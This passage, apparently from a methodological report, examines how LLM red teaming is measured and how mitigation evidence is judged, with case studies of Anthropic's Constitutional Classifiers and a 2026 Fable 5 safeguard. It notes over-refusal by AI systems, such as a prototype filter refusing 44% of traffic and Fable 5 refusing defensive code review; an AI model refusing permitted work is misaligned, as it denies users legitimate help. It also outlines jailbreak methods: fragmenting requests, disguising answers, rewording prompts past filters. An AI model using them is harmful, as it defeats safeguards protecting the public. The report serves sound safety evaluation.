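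The review covers only papers that call their work red teaming and appeared at those venues, so it leaves out preprints and industry reports. Wan and colleagues recorded each paper's datasets, definitions, judges and metrics, but not how many responses were sampled per goal, so their counts don't separate one-shot from best-of-*K* rates among the 66.

### How practitioners describe their work

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had built or reused red-teaming datasets. Twenty described red teaming as a search through a space of prompts far too large to cover, and judged the search by its attack success rate (ASR), coverage and prompt diversity. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, with harm defined in advance by labels and results scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false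 alarms.

Attack success rate (ASR) is an awkward measure of a search for harms because repeating one successful trick raises it. Several interviewees saw a similar problem with coverage, since the prompts in a large set may differ by only a few words. One interviewee found that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, were rewordings of each other.

Some interviewees also confused coverage with representativeness. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks. Suppose such a dataset has 50 requests in each of ten categories, but 91% of the harmful requests a chatbot receives from real users fall into one category and 1% into each of the other nine. If the chatbot complies with 2% of requests in the common category and 40% in each of the others, its ASR on the dataset is about 36%, but it complies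 with only about 5% of the harmful requests from real users. Another interviewee, who organised jailbreak contests, said "You can never say this is representative".

People who reused a dataset usually accepted its definitions of harm. However, one interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Another used mostly requests for illegal advice, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. In terms of the probabilistic threat model, he was choosing the weights in *D*. That is reasonable, but readers need to know about the choice to interpret the resulting rate.

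Interviewees also disagreed about what counted as a success. If a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones, some would call that a success because the model complied, and others would not because the instructions are useless. Only eight of the 22 interviewees reported using people to check results. One interviewee had run a contest with more than 2 million interactions, too many for people to read.

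Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about how companies test their products. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend replacing unguided search with scenarios built around particular users and settings, such as teenagers who treat a chatbot as a companion. This would help with measurement, because naming the users and the setting is a large part of defining a population. If scenarios replaced open-ended search entirely, though, teams would be less likely to find harms that the scenario writers hadn't imagined.

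### What observers saw at public events

The DEF CON contest's 21 fixed tasks also prevented contestants from finding harms nobody had listed, as Friedler, Singh and colleagues point out in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a brief published by the research institute Data & Society in October 2023. Some contestants thought this disqualified the contest as red teaming. The tasks defined success, which measurement needs, but contestants chose which tasks to try and how, so their attempts did not form a statistical sample.

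Even the contest's basic counts differ between accounts. Friedler and colleagues report more than 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 tasks, or over 21,000 in total, and say that judges accepted about half, which would imply more than 10,000 successful attacks. The organisers' initial figures are far lower, with 2,702 accepted out of 6,384. The two accounts may count different things, but neither explains the gap.

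Friedler and colleagues think red teaming works best when everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw, such as a model revealing a hidden credit card number. They think it works badly for contested ideas such as fairness, unless the organisers first define them precisely. They also warn against using it as a "seal of approval", because testers learn only about the tests they ran.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues later drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that most exercises have four steps. The organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, ask them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test future models. The last step covers both repair and testing, but none of the four involves deciding which uses or attacks the tests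 should represent.

Singh and colleagues also found that people use "attack" in two senses. Some mean only malicious acts, such as trying to gain unauthorised access, while others include any test under extreme or unexpected conditions. An ASR means something different in each case, since an "attacker" in the second sense may be an ordinary user with an odd question. The report calls for a public discussion of what level of safety people can reasonably expect, based on everyday experience of harm. Checking whether a product met that expectation would require an estimate of prevalence, which these events don't provide.

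### What developers say red teaming is for

Anthropic has described the purpose of red teaming in different ways. A short summary of the crowdworker study by Ganguli and colleagues lists two uses, finding specific vulnerabilities that deserve priority and collecting data for building safer systems, but does not mention measurement. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), however, calls red teaming a recognised technique "to measure and increase" the safety of systems.

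Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) comes closest to separating identifying harms from measuring them. It presents red teaming as a "precursor" to automated, quantitative evaluation. Experts first describe a threat and probe the model informally. As they learn what works, they standardise their methods and adjust their prompts to bring out the harm more effectively. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on those prompts, which become an automated test.

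The developer can easily rerun the resulting test on the next model. But the test consists of variations on attacks that experts had already refined, so the failure rate it produces isn't an estimate of how often the model would fail with new attacks or ordinary users. Anthropic also warns that developers use different techniques to assess the same threat, which makes it hard to compare the safety of their systems objectively.

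Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, name four goals: discovering new risks, testing whether mitigations hold, adding expert knowledge and providing an independent assessment. None of these goals requires measuring how often a harm occurs. They recommend outside testers particularly for systems so new that nobody yet knows what a benchmark should measure.

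OpenAI's work on GPT-4o's speech feature shows how a developer can move from identifying a harm to measuring it. Red teamers noticed that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, which gave it a definition of the harm that an evaluation could use. It then built mitigations and an evaluation to detect departures from those voices. Ahmad and colleagues describe this kind of decision as a key challenge after every campaign, because some examples fall under no existing policy and the company must decide whether to write one.

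It is harder to say what OpenAI's evaluation of the image generator DALL-E 3 measured. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the ones red teamers had written on subjects such as sexual content and self-harm. A language model turns each user's prompt into a request for DALL-E 3, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused or adequately rewritten the prompts that broke the rules. A pass rate from this test would measure how the language model handles such prompts, not how many harmful images DALL-E 3 produces, since a rewritten prompt could still lead to one. And because GPT-4 both wrote the prompts and judged the results, any kind of harm it fails to recognise could be missing from the prompts and also go undetected in the results.

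OpenAI's red teamers usually record the prompt and output, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. Ahmad and colleagues don't list failed attempts or their number among the common elements, so records of this kind can't be used to calculate even the share of attempts that succeeded. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest publicly disclosing information such as the versions and categories tested, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, could include all of this without showing how often the model produced harmful output.

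Later documents show that developers and testers can publish more. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card gave the size, grader and difficulty of its mental-health test along with the scores. The UK's AI Security Institute reported the real incidents it discovered separately from the attack rates it later measured in simulations. Readers can therefore distinguish evidence that the behaviour is possible from estimates of how often it occurs under test conditions.

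### What official texts ask for

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as organised testing to find a system's "flaws and vulnerabilities", which describes identification. Feffer and colleagues note that the order also directed agencies to write guidelines for red-teaming tests as a way of "assessing and managing" the safety of powerful models. Assessing safety also requires someone to decide how frequent or severe the flaws may be, and the definition gives no guidance on that. The order left the detailed standards to NIST, whose risk framework treats measuring as a separate function. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

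When NIST asked for advice on carrying out the order, companies, academics and civil society groups all wanted a clearer definition of red teaming. Even companies with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance. Some respondents, including OpenAI and Mozilla, recommended testing both the model and the complete system around it. These tests measure different quantities, because a filter may block a harmful reply before it reaches the user. A guideline that requires "the attack success rate" therefore has to specify whether the filters are on.

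The EU's AI Act, which the Council adopted in May 2024, makes adversarial testing part of the evaluation of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to Singh and colleagues, developers must disclose the measures they have in place for this testing. A developer could describe its testers, methods and schedule in detail without reporting an attack success rate. To compare two developers' rates, a regulator would also need to know what each counted as success, which attacks it used and how many attempts it made.

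### The case for doing both at once

Microsoft's guide treats measurement as a separate job from red teaming, but there are practical reasons to combine them, and automated tools already do. Ahmad and colleagues explain that one system can generate attacks and another can grade the outputs, so a single run produces both a list of failures and a set of scores. Repeating the run just to keep the two tasks separate would be wasteful.

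Cost is a more serious problem. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that expert red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. They see reusing the testers' prompts in automated evaluations as a way to get more value from the expense. Academic groups may also lose access to the models they test. One interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned his laboratory from its API because the group's red teaming broke the terms of use.

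Measurement can also uncover new harms. Another interviewee collected forum discussions in which users tried to "tame" a chatbot, then sorted them into six kinds of risk. A colleague elsewhere had fixed 22 categories before testing began. Sorting the material after collecting it leaves more to the researcher's judgement, but it can reveal a risk that nobody had listed. Reading real material can change how a harm is defined, too. Before labelling the responses in the evaluator comparison, Wan labelled 520 others as a pilot and used the pilot to write the rule for what counted as harmful.

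These are good reasons for the two tasks to share software, staff and some prompts, but pooling their results causes a problem. Suppose a small team can afford to have pharmacists read 500 replies from a medicine chatbot. It draws 300 at random from real conversations, and the pharmacists find 6 wrong doses. The other 200 come from an automated search and contain 50 wrong doses.

Reported separately, the random sample gives an estimated failure rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%, and the search gives 50 examples to learn from. Pooling the two gives 56 failures in 500 replies, or about 11%. If the team had taken 100 replies from real conversations and 400 from the search, with the same failure rate in each part, the pooled figure would have been about 20%. The increase would come entirely from how the team divided the 500 replies, not from a worse chatbot.

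One pipeline can serve both tasks if the team draws and reports the data for each separately. The team should fix the random sample's size and sampling method before seeing any results, and count every reply, however uninteresting. If the pharmacists discover a new kind of error in the sample, the team can add it to the list of harms and relabel all 300 replies under the new definition. If a language model does the labelling, the team should check its accuracy on each task's data separately.

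Reading the random sample still takes the pharmacists' time away from the search. If a single case would be enough to stop a release, or the harm is so rare that 300 replies would probably contain none, a small team may do better to spend all its time searching. It can then publish the examples it found and how thoroughly it searched, without a percentage.

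## Whether a mitigation worked: weak and strong evidence

After a developer changes a product in response to a red team's findings, someone has to check whether the change helped. Microsoft's guide recommends testing a product both with and without its mitigations, and warns that manual red teaming might not be enough to assess them. Four other kinds of evidence take much less work to gather, but a product can show all four without being any safer than before: the prompts that failed now pass, a second red-team round found fewer failures, attacks from a fixed set succeed less often, and nobody has reported an incident since the change.

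### Retesting the prompts that failed

The medicine chatbot's red team logged 40 wrong doses in 2,000 prompts. Suppose the developer adjusts the chatbot, reruns those 40 prompts once and gets 11 wrong doses. Failures seem to have fallen by about 73%.

An unchanged chatbot can produce the same result. Suppose it gives a wrong dose 1% of the time on each of 1,960 prompts and 51% of the time on each of the other 40. A single pass through all 2,000 yields 1,960 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.51 = 40 failures on average. About 20 of these come from the prompts it fails half the time, and the rest come from prompts it nearly always answers correctly but happened to get wrong on that run.

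On the retest, about half of the first 20 prompts fail again, an average of 10.4 failures. The other 20 almost all pass and add an average of 0.2, so the expected total is 10.6. If the developer reran all 2,000 prompts instead, about 40 would fail, including about 29 that passed the first time.

The general result follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* be a prompt's chance of failing on one run, and let E stand for the average over all the prompts tested. The expected share of prompts that fail the first run is E[*p*]. If the runs are independent, a prompt fails twice with probability *p*², so the expected share that fail both is E[*p*²]. Among the prompts that failed the first run,

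expected retest rate = E[*p*²] / E[*p*].

In the example this is 0.0053/0.02, or 26.5%. The rate depends on how unevenly the failures are spread, as the table shows for four chatbots that each average 40 failures per pass.

| How the 2,000 prompts behave | Retest rate | Failures on retest, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All fail 2% of the time | 2% | 0.8 |
| 200 fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 20% | 8 |
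| 40 fail 51% of the time, the rest 1% | 26.5% | 10.6 |
| 40 always fail, the rest never | 100% | 40 |

The developer can credit the fix with a fall in the count only in the last row. In the other rows, the count can fall even if the fix did nothing, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Doctors see it when they select patients for high blood pressure on one visit and find lower readings on the next, before any treatment. A judge's false alarms add to the effect, because a harmless reply that the judge flagged by chance will often pass the second time.

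The developer can fix this by rerunning the logged prompts on the old version as well. If each of the 40 prompts is run ten times, the old chatbot would fail in about 106 of the 400 runs. If the new one fails in 12 of 400, the developer has good evidence of an improvement on those prompts.

### Fixes that fit only the prompts found

Even a real improvement on the logged prompts may not carry over to others. Suppose the engineers paste 40 corrected answers into the chatbot's instructions, and failures on the logged prompts fall from 106 in 400 runs to 4. A pharmacist who hasn't seen the fix then writes a variant of each prompt, with another medicine or with the child's age in months instead of years. On these variants, the old version fails in 100 of 400 runs and the new version in 92. The fix corrected most answers to the logged prompts but left the chatbot about as bad as before at adjusting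 a dose for body weight.

This is overfitting, which means tuning something so closely to known cases that it does much worse on new ones. Rerunning the old version corrects for regression to the mean, which is a separate error, but it would not have exposed these engineers' mistake. Exposing it takes a held-out test, made of cases that nobody used to design or tune the fix.

The team learns more from a held-out test when its cases differ more from the ones the engineers saw. Lightly reworded prompts catch a fix that only matches exact phrases, but to find out whether the chatbot now handles body weight, the team should set aside whole medicines or whole ways of asking. Someone other than the engineers should keep the set, because it stops being held out once the engineers read its failures and adjust the fix. If the team builds the set from prompts that failed once, it must also run the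 set on both the old and new versions, or regression to the mean will again make the fix look better than it is.

### A second round with fewer findings

Suppose ten testers log 40 failures in 400 hours before a fix, and five testers log 12 in 150 hours after it. The count falls by 70%, but failures per hour fall only from 0.10 to 0.08, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Giving both rounds equal hours wouldn't make them comparable. Testers who have read the first log avoid repeating it, which Microsoft's shared spreadsheet encourages, and returning testers have already used their easiest ideas. A team that logs only new kinds of failure will tend to find fewer in each round whatever the developer does. A more skilled second team, however, may find more failures even if the product is safer, and the developer may throw out a good fix.

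Human red teaming can compare two versions of a system if the organiser randomly assigns each person to the old or new version, doesn't tell them which they have, and gives both groups the same time, pay and instructions. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study compared its models in much the same way.

### Old attacks on a new version

A fixed attack set removes differences between testers, because both versions receive identical prompts. The resulting rate is valid, but only for attacks that people wrote before the defence existed.

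Suppose the medicine chatbot gets a filter that compares every number followed by "mg" with the national formulary. On the old set of attacks, the attack success rate falls from 15% to 1%. An attacker who notices what the filter does can get around it by asking for the amount in words or spoonfuls. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

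Fixed sets are still useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old failure. A high success rate on old attacks is also clear evidence of a problem, since attackers can copy them. Adaptation matters much less for harms that people encounter by accident. Parents asking about a fever aren't trying to get around the filter, so a random sample of their past questions can be a fair test for a while.

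Adaptive testing can also give misleading results. If experts spend a month attacking the new version while the old version was tested with a list of public jailbreaks, the new version may look worse only because the attacks on it were stronger. For a fair comparison, attackers need the same budget and the same chance to adapt to each version.

### A quiet period after the fix

A lack of new reports is evidence that a fix worked only if the developer would have expected reports without it. If reports of a harm arrive once every six months on average, the probability of a month with no reports is 85% even if the fix did nothing, and the probability of three such months in a row is 61%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it takes about 18 months for that probability to fall to 5%.

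If a chatbot usually drew 20 complaints a month, a month with none would be very strong evidence that something had changed, though not necessarily the chatbot's accuracy. A fix can also affect reporting. If the new version adds cautious language to every dose it gives, parents may blame themselves for a wrong dose and not complain. Developers also tend to act after an unusually bad month, which an ordinary month would usually follow even without a fix.

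### Comparing two versions fairly

A sound comparison uses one estimand for both versions, with the same definition of a wrong dose and the same population of conversations. The team then draws fresh cases, because the cases that prompted the fix are biased in its favour. It should also decide in advance how many cases to use and what size of improvement would matter.

For single questions, the team can send each one to both versions. Suppose it sends 1,000 questions about children's doses. The old version gets 200 wrong and the new version gets 100 wrong, including 90 that both get wrong. The evidence for the fix comes from the questions on which the versions differ, which are the 110 that only the old version got wrong and the 10 that only the new one did. Those 10 are worth reading because the fix may have caused the errors.

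Pairing works badly for long conversations, where a user's second message depends on the first reply. For these, the team can randomly assign live users to versions. Either way, pharmacists should label replies without knowing which version produced them. If a program labels the replies, the team should check and report its error rates separately for each version, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

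Rare harms require large samples. To detect a fall from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance that the test will detect it) at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

conversations. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, *n* is about 47,000. The old version would produce 47 wrong doses on average and the new one between 23 and 24. Chance gives the gap between two such counts a standard deviation of about 8.4, so the expected gap is 2.8 standard deviations, which is the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula. At two minutes per conversation, pharmacists would need more than 3,000 hours to read both samples.

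The team can avoid most of that work if it knows where the failures are. The chatbot from the earlier sections goes wrong only on questions about children's doses, which make up 0.5% of conversations, and it gets 20% of them wrong. Halving its overall error rate means cutting that 20% to 10%. By the formula, detecting that change takes about 200 children's questions per version. With pairing, and the same overlap as in the 1,000-question example, about 90 questions would be enough. Software can easily pick these questions out of the traffic. The team should still read some other conversations in case the fix introduced errors there.

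For harm under attack, the report should state how many attackers or attempts there were, how much time the attackers had, and what they knew about the defence. It should also count the requests that the new version wrongly refuses, because refusing more questions is an easy way to lower the rate of wrong doses.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first design, one classifier read the user's message and another read the model's reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The published tests include a search for failures and separate estimates of rates.

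*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme to find jailbreaks in a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No report showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, although nine showed it answering more than six.

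The programme was good at finding flaws. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, and it led Anthropic to discover a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged a reply. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example by drawing out very long answers that earned points through their length. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Few companies would ship such a filter, and its resistance to attack was weak evidence about any filter that refused less.

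Anthropic then trained a less restrictive version of the classifiers, focused on chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts that they had generated with techniques not used to vary the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations.

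That increase amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary, reports that it was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. But the sample doesn't rule out a real increase, and 0.38% of a million conversations is 3,800. Sharma and colleagues also found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions.

The 86% comes from a demanding set of attacks, because the researchers had discarded attempts that didn't work on a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, Claude gave harmful answers about 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% of the time with the prototype's classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think the 14% is low because red teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. Both starting figures depend on the attacks tested, so neither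 is a general success rate against Claude without classifiers. The two tests also used slightly different models and grading rules, but the rate of harmful answers fell sharply in both.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that results for the improved method may not be fully representative, because the bounty hunters had attacked the prototype and not the version with few refusals. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants learned straight away whether an answer was detailed enough, which real attackers wouldn't know, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

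The universal jailbreak is consistent with the fall from 86% to under 5%, because the classifiers can stop most of a fixed set of attempts and still have a weakness that one skilled person finds within a week. But it weakened the evidence from the bounty programme, in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That result now seemed to apply only to a very strict prototype and the people who had attacked it.

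#### The later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further attacks exposed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking fragments, or have the model disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the reply missed the meaning. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request, and then two-stage systems that use less compute, in which a light filter passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one.

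Paid red teamers attacked each system. The table counts high-risk findings, which are attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The intervals, calculated for this report from the counts, treat the findings as independent events.

| System | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million attempts (95% interval) | Traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
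|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. The counts support this but are too small to establish it. If the earlier design and the production system were equally easy to break, their 14 combined findings would split at least this favourably for the production system about 15% of the time. The classifiers also guarded three different Claude models across the rounds, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the guarded model matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends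 mainly on the classifiers. The comparison still relies on a later round producing fewer findings, though dividing by the number of attempts makes it stronger evidence.

Their separate test set is stronger evidence in one respect, because its exchanges, about 7,000 in all, come from red teamers whose work Anthropic never used to train the classifiers. A classifier therefore couldn't do well just by learning one tester's habits. However, the researchers weighted combinations of classifiers to minimise the success rate on that same test set, so the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. They found that equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination, so the bias there is probably small.

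The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% extra compute. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but the original figure is an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, while the new one is the share of queries flagged during a month of real traffic. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the earlier design, and the exchange classifier refused less than the production system does. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly refused.

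Later testing again found jailbreaks that the bounty hunters had not. In their round against the two-stage system, they found no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI also reports finding universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

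These rates apply only where the filters are running. In August 2026, *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms its contractors used. Anthropic disclosed this in its own risk report. A hypothetical filter that stops 95% of the attacks it sees stops only 85.5% overall if a tenth of all attacks bypass it. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal the difference, so a developer also has to check what share of its traffic passes through the filter.

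### The fix for Claude Fable 5

The evidence for another Anthropic fix in 2026 was much weaker. On 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it everywhere. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of its safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic retrained a classifier, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases".

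A high block rate on the technique in Amazon's report shows little more than that the prompts that failed before now pass. Anthropic retrained the classifier to recognise that technique, so even an overfitted classifier would achieve a high rate. To judge whether the model had become harder to misuse, a reader would need the block rate for variants that the engineers hadn't seen, and for attackers who knew about the new classifier. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated both the old and the new safeguards, which is a better kind of check.

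People also disagreed about whether the original behaviour was a failure. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports the account of Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she was the only outside expert to read the report. In her account, Fable 5 refused to check code with known flaws for security problems, but repaired the code when the researchers asked it to "fix" it, and later wrote test scripts. Moussouris calls this standard defensive work and denies that it was a jailbreak. If she is right, the 99% is largely a rate of wrongly refused requests, so a higher number is worse.

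Anthropic's own findings also suggest that the fix prevented little harm. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could spot the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, so the user may still get much the same help from the older model.

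Anthropic said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* adds that the company hoped to reduce these false alarms later. "More" could mean one extra refusal in 10,000 requests or one in 20. Without the actual rate, nobody can judge whether the benefit of the fix outweighs the disruption to ordinary programmers.

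### When one bypass is enough

Security researchers may find these demands lopsided. A developer needs tens of thousands of conversations to show that a fix halved a rare harm, while a critic can claim that the fix failed by pointing to a single bypass.

Whether the critic is right depends on what the developer claimed. If it was complete protection, one verified bypass disproves the claim. The sample size and attack budget don't matter, because the claim allowed no exceptions. The critic only has to show that the output is harmful under the agreed definition and that the fix was running at the time.

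A single bypass doesn't disprove a claim that a fix makes harm rarer or attacks harder. The universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public demo showed that Constitutional Classifiers don't stop every such attack, but it didn't show how much effort they add for most attackers. Anthropic doesn't claim complete protection, and when Fable 5 returned, it said that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".
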